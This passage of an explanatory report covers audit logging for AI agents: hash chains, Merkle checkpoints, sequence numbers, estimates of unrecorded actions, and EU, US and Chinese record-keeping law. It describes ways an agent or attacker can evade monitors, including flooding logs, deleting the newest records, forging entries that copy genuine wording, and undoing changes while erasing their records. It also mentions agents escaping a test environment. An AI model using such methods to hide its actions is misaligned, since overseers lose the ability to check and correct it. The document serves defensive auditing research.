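If these defences fail and the queue fills up, the system can either keep working and lose records (fail-open) or stop working (fail-closed). An attacker who floods a fail-open log can act unrecorded. If the system is fail-closed, the flood halts the service, which may be what the attacker wanted.

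Pathak and Jain measured this trade-off with AI agents, though they used attacks on individual records instead of floods. In their test system, five agents processed online orders while a monitor checked signed records of the agents' actions and blocked violations. When an attacker forged records, 18.4 per cent of the attacks got past the monitor under fail-open and 1.3 per cent under fail-closed. Fail-closed reduced availability by 8.2 per cent, because the monitor refused operations it couldn't verify.

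The result was different when the attacker suppressed records. Under both settings, 7.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but fail-closed reduced availability by 11.5 per cent. The monitor detected the other 92.3 per cent in either case, and neither setting can respond to an undetected gap. A flood resembles the forgery test in that the software usually detects that its queue is full and can stop in time. But a flood could reduce availability far more, because it affects every record in the queue.

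The operator can choose the setting separately for each kind of action. Pathak and Jain used fail-closed only for high-risk operations, which involved the personal data of people in the EU and made up 18 per cent of the total. An agent could similarly keep answering questions and drafting messages during a logging failure, but wait to send money or delete files. An attacker who flooded the log could then delay only the riskiest actions and hide only the least harmful ones. This works badly if stopping is also dangerous. For example, an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation should probably keep running unrecorded, with a person watching it.

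A reserve on the local disk makes the choice less frequent. Ten gigabytes hold 2,500 compact transcripts of 4 megabytes each, or about six hours of sessions for a company that runs 10,000 a day. If the connection breaks, engineers have those six hours to fix it before anything has to stop. A program that writes 10 megabytes a second fills the same reserve in 17 minutes, so the reserve needs quotas as well.

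Stopping only the source of the flood is better still. Pathak and Jain's system cuts off any agent that commits too many violations in a short time and keeps it isolated until a person reviews the case. If an operator applied the same rule to agents that exceed their logging quota, an agent that tried to hide its actions by flooding the log would lose its access to tools while the other agents kept working. An attacker who could send records under another agent's name could use the rule to shut that agent down, so the rule requires the signed identities that *AUDITA* finds missing from standard formats.

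A fail-closed design also puts pressure on the operator. If floods halt a service several times in a week, managers will be tempted to let it run without logging until engineers find the cause. The attacker can then send one more flood and act while nothing is being recorded.

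## Can missing records be detected and counted?

After a flood of records or an outage, an investigator has to work out whether the surviving records are complete. Cryptography can prove that nobody has changed the stored records and, with outside help, can reveal that someone removed the newest ones, but it can't reveal actions that nobody recorded. To find those, operators number their records, look for periods without any, and compare separate logs. Under the right conditions, they can also use statistics to estimate how many actions no log recorded.

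### Hash chains and tail deletion

A hash is the kind of fingerprint described earlier, a code that software calculates from a text. In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it. Suppose an agent handles a refund and leaves five records:

1. The agent reads a customer's complaint.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It asks to refund $450.
4. A policy check allows the refund.
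5. The agent sends the money.

An auditor checks this log by recalculating the five hashes and comparing them with the stored ones. If someone has changed the amount in record 3 to $45, the third hash no longer matches. Replacing that hash doesn't hide the change, because the fourth depends on the original third, and the fifth on the fourth. Removing record 3 breaks the chain in the same way. An intruder could recalculate every hash from the change onwards, so developers usually add a signature made with a secret key.

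If someone deletes record 5 and its hash, though, the other four still form a valid chain, identical to the log just before the agent sent the money. The auditor will see a request and an approval but no payment, and no sign that a record is missing.

This can happen without an attacker. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The program saves each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and refuses to answer if it can't. Databases normally confirm a save only once the record is on disk. Shaw switched to a faster setting that confirms earlier, then killed the database in five runs. Each time, the database lost at least one decision that the client had already received, seven in all, and every chain still verified. Shaw noticed the losses only because the test client kept its own list of answers.

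Shaw ran the system 70 times with the normal setting, including 65 runs with a fault such as a crash, a network failure or a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, the chain contained every decision that a client received. The tests ran on one laptop and did not include a power cut. Saving before answering limited each customer's chain to about 58 decisions a second at acceptable speed, which is ample for most groups of agents but not the largest.

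### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

A Merkle tree joins hashes in pairs instead of in a line. With the same five records, the software first calculates a hash for each one, *a* to *e*. It combines *a* and *b* into *ab*, *c* and *d* into *cd*, and those two into *abcd*. The fifth hash has no partner, so the software combines *abcd* and *e* at the top of the tree into a single hash called the root.

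```
             root
            /    \
        abcd      e
        /  \      |
      ab    cd    5
     / \    / \
    a   b  c   d
    |   |  |   |
    1   2  3   4
```

An operator can prove that one record is in the log without showing the others, which is an advantage when the log is full of private conversations. For record 3, the operator supplies *d*, *ab* and *e*. The auditor calculates *c* from the record, combines it with *d*, then *ab*, then *e*, and checks that the result is the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kilobytes.

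A tree is no better than a chain at revealing tail deletion. If someone deletes record 5, the root of the remaining tree is *abcd*, which is a valid root for four records. To expose the deletion, somebody beyond the operator's control has to hold a checkpoint, which gives the log's record count and its latest hash or root. If the last checkpoint gives a count of five, the operator can't later present four records undetected.

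The tree also makes checkpoints easy to compare. Suppose a customer kept the root *abcd* when the log had four records, and the operator now presents five. The operator supplies *e*, and the customer combines it with *abcd* to get the new root. This proves that the first four records are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the general rules for such proofs. It was written for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

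When one of those public logs accepts a certificate, it also returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator can't provide it, the receipt is evidence that the log wasn't run properly. Logs of AI agents' actions could issue receipts too. If a payment service required a receipt from the agent's log before moving money, it would still have the receipt if the payment record were later deleted, and the operator couldn't prove that the record was in the log.

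The newest records can go missing unnoticed until the next checkpoint, because nobody outside has yet noted that they exist. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) explains that this period lasts as long as the time between checkpoints, and proposes a checkpoint for every pass through an agent's loop. If a log receives ten records a minute and its operator sends out a checkpoint every hour, up to 600 records can vanish unnoticed. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred records at a time had no checkpoint yet. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator can also show different versions of a log to different people, so the people who hold checkpoints need to compare them.

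Even well-designed schemes can fail in use. Journald, the logging program on most Linux systems, can seal its log so that an intruder who takes over the machine can't rewrite older entries. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities caused by how journald used the cryptography rather than by the cryptography itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of software flaws, describes how an attacker can cut the end off a sealed log and resume sealing without the integrity check showing an error. The developers reportedly denied that this was a vulnerability. Nitro, the faster logger described in the previous section, combines its records' signatures into one that always reflects the latest log. Zhao and colleagues state that this fully prevents truncation.

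All these methods protect only records that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle proofs and checkpoints on a public blockchain to protect agents' records, but lists completeness as a non-goal. Zhao, whose invented email case showed that a valid log can omit an action, also proves that outside checkpoints don't solve this problem, because they confirm only what the agent's team submitted, and the team can leave out any action it wants to hide.

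### Sequence numbers

A simple way to detect missing records is to number them. If an auditor has records 1, 2, 4 and 5, record 3 is missing. ManKier's *secure-logging* describes a feature of syslog-ng, a common logging program, that puts a number in front of each message and stores a running count in a separate file. If the count is 1,000 and the log contains 950 messages, 50 are missing. The auditor needs the separate count to detect messages missing from the end of the log, because their loss leaves no gap in the numbers.

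A gap in the numbering can reveal lost records only if software assigns the numbers before the records can be lost. Shaw's database numbered decisions as it stored them. When it lost the newest ones in a crash, it resumed from the last surviving number, so the sequence had no gap. If the agent program had assigned a number when it made each tool call, the loss would have left a gap, as long as a later record survived.

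An action that bypasses the system assigning the numbers never gets one, so its absence leaves no gap. If numbering restarts at 1 in every agent session, losing a whole session also leaves no gap. The numbers may also count something other than actions. In Theodoro's experiment, they counted every request to a tool, including requests that changed nothing, so five missing numbers might mean two missing actions or none.

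### "Still alive" records

On a quiet system, an empty hour in a log could mean that nothing happened or that logging failed. Operators can distinguish the two by having the logging software write a "still alive" record at regular intervals, even when there is nothing else to log, so that if those records stop, they know logging has failed.

Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' AWS accounts, lets customers detect missing log files. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service delivers a signed digest every hour containing a hash of each log file from that hour. A valid digest that lists no files shows that CloudTrail delivered none, and a missing digest marks a period that the customer can't check. In one example from AWS, the check reports that 63 of 63 log files are valid, but only 22 of 23 digests. The tool can't check the files listed in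 the invalid digest, so an auditor who reads only the first figure will overlook an hour of unverified activity.

Short outages can fall between two "still alive" records. If software writes one every minute, a 15-second outage has a 25 per cent chance of preventing one, and a 45-second outage has a 75 per cent chance.

A health check can also pass when logging has failed, because it tests a part of the system that still works. Test software queried the health check in Shaw's program four times a second, and it answered every time while the database was down and the program couldn't record any decisions. A better check sends a test event along the same route as the real records and confirms that it arrives. If Anthropic had used the contractors' platforms to send a harmless prompt each day that was designed to trigger its classifiers, it would probably have noticed the missing flags within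 a day instead of after eleven months.

### Comparing independent logs

An auditor can also compare the agent's log with one that somebody else keeps, such as the mail gateway's log in Zhao's case. The auditor has to look for entries missing from either log, because the agent's log may also contain an email that was never sent.

Dai and colleagues tested how well they could detect altered transcripts by comparing them with a record kept outside the agent program. That record covered processes, file changes and traffic with the model. They altered copies of the transcripts by removing, rewriting or inventing one item in each. On runs of GPT-5.5, with all the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts.

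Reading the transcripts was much less reliable. In another set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, working in groups of three, recognised 37 per cent of the altered copies.

The comparison's accuracy also depends on its rules. On a set of transcripts in five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of the false alarms occurred because the final tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so the record of model traffic doesn't include it. After the researchers added exceptions for cases like this, only one false alarm remained. They also gave an AI attacker the rules and had it write 100 false entries over two rounds. The original check caught all 65 entries with new wording but missed the 35 that copied genuine sentences from the transcript.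 A stricter version, given a one-line fix after the first round, caught all 50 entries in the second round.

If an agent program falsifies both its transcript and what it sends to the model, the record of model traffic will contain the same false information. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The separate record of processes still contained the failure codes, so the falsification could be detected in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

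Two logs can also differ when neither has lost anything. Shaw's chain contained 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer. A client set to fail closed doesn't act without an answer, so an auditor who found one of these decisions without a matching action could wrongly conclude that a record was missing. In another test, 65 actions were logged both as approved by the program and as carried out without approval, because the client had stopped waiting shortly before the approval was ready.

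Even a careful comparison of two logs finds only actions that appear in at least one of them. If a crash removes an action from both, the comparison will miss it.

### Estimating what every log missed

Theodoro used the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions appeared in none of them. His test rig had lost records through ordinary software failures. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, they probably marked about half of the fish in the lake.

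For an AI agent, the first list is the telemetry, which includes every action recorded in a span or an access log. The second list is the end state, which shows the changes that survive and the messages the agent sent. If *T* actions appear only in the telemetry, *E* only in the end state and *B* in both, the estimated number in neither is *E* × *T* ÷ *B*.

Suppose 120 actions appear only in the telemetry, 12 only in the end state and 180 in both, so the auditor can see 312. The formula gives 120 × 12 ÷ 180 = 8 actions missing from both, for a total of 320.

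The telemetry recorded 180 of the 192 actions in the end state, or 93.75 per cent. If it recorded the same share of all actions, the 300 actions it recorded are 93.75 per cent of the total, so there were 320 actions.

The estimate depends on the assumption that lost actions are as likely to appear in the end state as recorded ones. Suppose the true total is 320 and the telemetry lost 20 actions. In the example, 12 of those 20 appeared in the end state. If later work had overwritten most of them and only 5 appeared, the auditor would see 305 actions and estimate that 3 more were missing from both sources. The estimate would be 308, which is 12 too low, and the auditor could not detect the error from the calculation.

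### The live test

Theodoro recorded sessions of AI agents doing office-style tasks and, in each run, replayed 24 of them through two programs that shared no numbering. One program sent its tool calls through a gateway and the other sent them directly. A separate ledger, which the estimator had no access to, counted every action. Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions.

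In the 300 main runs, mentioned earlier, Theodoro killed both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, the spans missed 19 per cent of actions and the access logs missed 30 per cent. The 6.8 per cent of actions that appeared in no log and left no trace in the end state came to about 23 per run.

Theodoro chose the estimator and the test of success before the main runs and published both. The estimator gives a single figure and a range meant to contain the true count 95 per cent of the time. The range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 per cent. The table compares the estimator with simpler methods on the same runs.

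| Method | Runs in which it included the true count | Average error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from telemetry and end state | 269 of 277 | 0.5 too low |
| Counting gaps in sequence numbers | 34 of 277 | 21.2 too low |
| Counting every action seen in any log | 2 of 277 | 22.6 too low |
| Estimate from the two telemetry logs alone | 10 of 277 | 54.3 too low |

The last row shows how much the method depends on the end state. The same outage stopped both relays, so an action missing from the spans was often missing from the access logs too. The two logs therefore agreed far more than independent logs would, which led the formula to give a low estimate of how much they had missed.

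The estimate is better at giving the total number of actions than the number missing. The range was typically 32 actions wide, which is only about a tenth of the total but more than the 23 actions missing on average. An auditor could say that a run had roughly 320 to 350 actions, but would have much less idea whether the logs had missed five or thirty.

The 277 runs also exclude 23 that broke the study's timing or integrity rules, for instance because a tool call was late. Most of these happened when the laptop running the tests went to sleep or was on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300, or just under 90 per cent. Theodoro had set a standard of at least 90 per cent after allowing for chance. The 277 runs met this standard, but the stricter count was inconclusive. Twenty of the excluded runs had complete data, and the range contained the true count in 19 of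 them, so the exclusions probably didn't hide a serious weakness.

### Failures that leave no sign

Before the live test, Theodoro ran four studies in which a program removed records from agents' complete logs. This let Theodoro introduce one kind of problem at a time. These studies used a slightly different estimator that relied on the same overlap. The table shows how often its 95 per cent range contained the true count with and without each problem.

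| Problem | With the problem | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| The same, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose steps no log lists | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| A log that loses all the steps of a batch together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| A fifth more loss among actions the end state can't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

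**Inexact matching** goes wrong when two actions have the same effect. If an agent restarts a server twice and each log loses a different restart, an auditor who matches records by effect will think both logs recorded the same one. Such repeated actions are common in infrastructure work. An exact identifier for each action solved the problem, but only if the records carrying it were sound. When 5 per cent of the records in all three logs were duplicates, the range contained the true count 9.4 per cent of the time.

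Batch tools let an agent run a script with many operations in a single call. A log may then contain the script's text but no record for each operation. One agent ran 86 per cent of its actions through a batch tool, and another ran 97 per cent. Reading the operations from the script's text helps only if the log keeps the script, because losing the script removes every operation in it.

Loss that depends on the action is the most worrying problem because even a small amount sharply lowers the success rate. Increasing the loss by a tenth among actions that couldn't be seen in the end state reduced the success rate to 64.7 per cent, and an increase of a fifth reduced it to 18.7 per cent. The ranges were barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

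A relay outage causes records to be lost in blocks. The estimator treats 12 losses from one outage as 12 separate pieces of evidence, so the range it gives is too narrow. To correct this, Theodoro widened the range according to how much the sessions in a run differed from one another. In a further simulation, this raised the success rate to 95.2 per cent but made the range 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The live test used this wider range.

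### When a simple counter is better

If one trusted counter numbers every action and an auditor can read its last number, that number is the total. Often, though, the only numbers left are those on the surviving records. The auditor then has to count the gaps and estimate how many records are missing from the end. Theodoro compared this method with the overlap estimate in simulations. The table gives the share of trials in which each method's range contained the true count. The figures for the overlap estimate differ slightly from those above because Theodoro repeated the simulations with new random losses.

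| Kind of loss | Overlap estimate | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost one at a time | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| A fifth more loss among actions the end state can't show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 | 57.4% | 0% |
| All three logs of a session share the same loss rate | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| A twentieth of actions bypass the counter | 92.6% | 0.2% |

When records disappeared one at a time, both the counter and the overlap estimate worked, though the counter's range was about a third narrower. The counter was also far better when the loss depended on the kind of action, because any missing action leaves a gap in the numbers. But even a small amount of traffic that bypassed the counter ruined its estimate. A company that can force every agent action through one gateway should number the actions there and copy the latest number to somewhere safe. It should use the overlap estimate only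 for systems where actions can't all be sent through one gateway.

### Six conditions for relying on the estimate

From these results, Theodoro derived six conditions for using the estimate:

1. No trusted counter covers every action. If one does, the auditor should read it instead.
2. The logs identify each action exactly, with an identifier that the agent program or its libraries assign and the model can't change.
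3. At least two logs list every action on every route, including the steps inside a script, and no log loses a batch as a whole.
4. One record is of a different kind from the rest, as the end state is from the telemetry.
5. The actions that the telemetry logs both lost are as visible in that other record as the actions they kept.
6. The range allows for losses in blocks.

An auditor has to check these conditions by reviewing how the system works, because the estimate looks the same whether or not they hold. Theodoro published a tool that reads a description of a system's logs and warns, for example, if all the logs pass through one relay. The tool can't check whether the description is accurate.

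The fifth condition is the hardest to check because it concerns actions that the auditor can't see. In the live test, Theodoro could use the ledger to check it. The end state showed 59.6 per cent of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4 per cent of the others. These rates were so close partly because Theodoro spread the session starts over 100 seconds, so each outage hit some sessions early and others late. Later steps often overwrite earlier ones, so the end state showed 44 per cent of the actions from the first fifth of a session and 81 per cent of those from the last fifth.

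Real agents often start at the same time. If an outage removed only the first fifth of every session, the estimate would be too low by about one action for every three lost. The same problem arises when investigating a single session, which investigators often need to do.

A dishonest agent could break the fifth condition deliberately by making a change, undoing it and deleting the log entries for both. The live test didn't include such an agent. In the earlier studies, Theodoro told some agents how the count worked and asked them to keep the count low. But these agents didn't know which route to use, and they found no new way to avoid the logs.

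The study has other limits. One person designed and ran it, on one laptop with one arrangement of logs, and each main run had a single outage. The agents' sessions were recordings, so the agents couldn't react when a reply went missing. Each run drew its 24 sessions from a pool of only 72, so the 277 runs are not fully independent, and Theodoro could not rule out that this makes the result look more certain than it is. Theodoro also chose the mix of tasks, which determined how much the end state could show. In the study's favour, Theodoro published the success criteria in advance, predicted that the estimator would fail the main one, and reported the runs both with and without exclusions. The result is good evidence that the method can work, but it does not show how well the method would work on a particular company's logs.

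Even an accurate count doesn't recover the missing records. In the example with 320 actions, an auditor would know that about eight were missing, but not what they were, which agent took them or whether they did any harm. This group includes only actions that left no trace in the end state, so they could all be drafts that an agent later replaced, or one could be a permission that an agent gave itself and removed an hour later.

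## What do laws and proposed rules require?

Auditors can test a log for gaps only if someone has kept it, and most AI companies still decide for themselves what to keep and for how long. The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt to settle this by law, but its logging rules don't apply yet. When they do, they will cover a limited group of systems and set no general standard for how complete a log must be.

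### What the EU AI Act requires a system to record

The rules cover high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or policing. Others are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, gives the example of a recruiter who uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise CVs. That use isn't high-risk, but if the recruiter's company builds an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the agent may be high-risk and the company may become its provider. Most coding and office agents fall outside the rules.

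Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, shows that Article 12 has not changed. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially
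- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

For most systems the Act doesn't list the events to log, so the provider has to judge whether a prompt, a tool call or a blocked action is relevant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's Recital 71, an explanatory paragraph that gives traceability as the reason for keeping records.

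Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At a minimum, the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The words "each use" make this the one part of Article 12 that clearly rules out sampling. The minimum requires input data only for matches, so if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the log may hold no image with which to investigate the mistake. Leaving out the other images protects the privacy of passers-by but makes it harder to measure how often the system misses someone.

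### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, in particular on data protection, can override both articles, so six months is not an absolute minimum.

Each duty also covers only the logs that the organisation controls. If a company runs a hiring agent under zero data retention, the model's provider has no prompts or outputs to keep, and the company's own log may be the only one. *Right to History* argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, but when an agent runs on someone's own computer, that person may be the only one in charge of its log. The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

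Several agents can also share one decision, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then captures all of it. Even if each company keeps its own log for six months, an investigator may be unable to match the logs to each other, because the Act doesn't require a shared identifier.

Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, along with records of their quality management and any decisions by outside certifiers. The documentation includes a description of changes to the system, which Ezell and colleagues wanted investigators to have. Three years after an incident, an investigator could learn how the system worked and what it was designed to log, but the logs might no longer exist.

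### Access to logs and incident reports

Article 21 requires providers to give a national authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give this access to people harmed by the system. Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets, ask only for data it strictly needs, and delete the data once it no longer needs them.

The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would normally include ChatGPT and Claude. For these systems, the new Article 75a lets the Office order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, in effect a legal hold without a lawsuit. Because the order would come under EU law, a provider could probably rely on it to refuse a European user's erasure request,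 which it couldn't do with the American court order of 2025.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

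The article does not expressly suspend the deletion of logs. Suppose a deployer deletes its logs after six months, or about 182 days, and a complaint 170 days after a hiring decision reveals that its system discriminated against the applicant. The report is due on day 185, three days after the record of the decision is deleted. A careful company would stop the deletion on day 170, but one that didn't might argue that deleting a log on schedule does not alter the system.

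### The new dates

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

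The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) supports the second reason. Member states should have designated their authorities by August 2025, but a year later only a few had given the Commission a single point of contact.

The delay can extend past the new date, because the Act generally covers a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the logging rules. CMS describes this to businesses as a "strategically valuable opportunity". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption,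 though the Act does not specify whether a new underlying model is a significant design change.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and incident reports, are in a different chapter that the regulation did not postpone. Formally, they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* interprets them as binding providers of AI in regulated products from that date.

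That reading has two problems. First, the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Second, the exemption for existing systems is worded broadly. Under it, the whole Act, not only the postponed chapter, applies to those systems only if their design changes after the new date, so any system on sale today would be exempt. CMS describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the postponed rules alone. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 could have helped, but it was due in August 2025 and had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum did its review. A cautious provider should report serious incidents now, but a regulator would have trouble punishing one that didn't.

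### Standards on AI logging

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Two standards on logging are in progress. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis and the European standard prEN 18229-1 ties it to the Act.

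The international standard on AI system logging was at the final-draft stage in June 2026, the last before publication. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its content as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives the standard a 2026 number but still lists the European version as a final draft.

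The European standard is further behind. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. Even if that date holds, providers will have only about six months to build systems that follow the final text before the first deadline.

The draft would improve on the Act by requiring providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. That could mean keeping them for far longer than six months, and it is the right test for incidents that take a long time to discover. The test is hard to apply because a provider has to estimate how long identification and attribution will take, and its own records tend to understate the delay.

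The draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from its logs. The purpose is to let an authority or the provider check that the system worked as approved and within its intended use. A log could meet this definition without being good enough to explain a particular decision, which is more demanding.

Its definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness", comes from an older security standard and combines two properties, though a log can have one without the other. A provider might cite a valid hash chain as proof of integrity and so imply that the log is complete.

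### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 does not expressly forbid companies to log only a sample of sessions, except for biometric identification. A provider could argue that a 10 per cent sample shows well enough whether a system performs as approved, and so gives the level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" that the Act requires. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for software that checks companies against the Act, flags "sampling-only logging" as a gap. That is the better reading for decisions about individuals, because a log that leaves out nine applicants in ten is of little use for identifying a risk that affected one of them. No regulator or court has decided the point.

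**Tolerable loss.** The EU AI Act sets no limit on lost records. If a hiring system logs one record for each of 200,000 applicants a year and its logging software drops 2 per cent of them, 4,000 applicants have no record of how the system treated them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. This might cover an overflowing queue, but the article gives no figure for acceptable loss and no method for measuring it. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep automatically generated logs, but a company could argue that this doesn't cover records its software never wrote.

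**Disclosure of gaps.** No provision expressly requires a company to announce that part of its log is missing, and a gap is not in itself a serious incident. However, a provider that believes its system breaks the rules must correct it and tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, so it would have to disclose a logging failure serious enough to breach Article 12. The AI Office can also fine a company within its authority for supplying incomplete or misleading information, so handing over a log without mentioning a known gap would be risky.

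Civil courts may put more pressure on companies to keep logs than regulators do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and must presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. This gives companies a reason to keep logs that help them. The outcome is less clear if a company deleted the log on schedule before anyone complained.

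**Internal research models.** The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI intended ExploitGym to be isolated, and its agents escaped from it. Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these duties begin once a model is on the market, and that most of the attack came from a model that was never put on the market. The breach may therefore fall largely outside Europe's AI rules.

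A log may meet the recording duty and still not help the person supervising the system much. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14, which requires effective human oversight, is a firmer basis than Article 12 for demanding records that people can interpret. A company can't use a log to show that oversight worked if nobody can tell from it whether a supervisor had a real chance to intervene.

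### Rules outside the EU

California already has a stricter retention rule for employment decisions. Since 1 October 2025, regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with applications, selection criteria and other personnel records. The data include the employer's inputs, the system's outputs and any data used to customise the system for that employer. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. The rule covers "any and all" such records that the employer creates or receives, but it doesn't require the system to create them, so an employer whose software logs little will have little of this data to keep.

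California's law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If they redact the safety documents they publish, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law covers internal research models in a way that the EU Act does not, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by whether it is on sale, and requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. But loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January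 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days. Neither law requires a complete log of what a model did.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term that covers almost any company with an online service, to keep network logs for at least six months. The law is already in force and covers ordinary chatbots, but the network logs don't have to contain prompts or outputs. Under China's labelling rules of September 2025, a service that provides AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request must keep a record of it for at least six months.

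Newer Chinese guidance is closer to what investigators need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes a national framework that tells operators of large models to log system and user activity. It also cites China's national cyber emergency centre, whose security advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw calls for a "complete operational log audit mechanism".

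Financial regulators have set the most demanding requirements for complete records. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep their business communications for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A firm that stores them electronically must either use a format that nobody can erase or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate a changed or deleted record. Its system must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. An AI agent's email to a client would presumably count as a business communication, just like an employee's, but it is less certain that the agent's prompts and tool calls would.

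The SEC also treats a missing record as an offence, without having to prove that the record concealed fraud. Since 2021 it has fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business in private messages that the firms did not keep. The EU Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, but a regulator would first have to decide how much log loss amounts to a breach.

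### Proposals for AI agents

The US federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could sensibly include rules on logs, since an auditor can't check whether a control worked without a record of when it ran. Useful rules would require companies to log internal test runs and measure what the logs miss.

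Some states have used existing powers instead. According to The Next Web, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena. Such demands can save evidence quickly, but they come only after an incident is known and protect only records that still exist.

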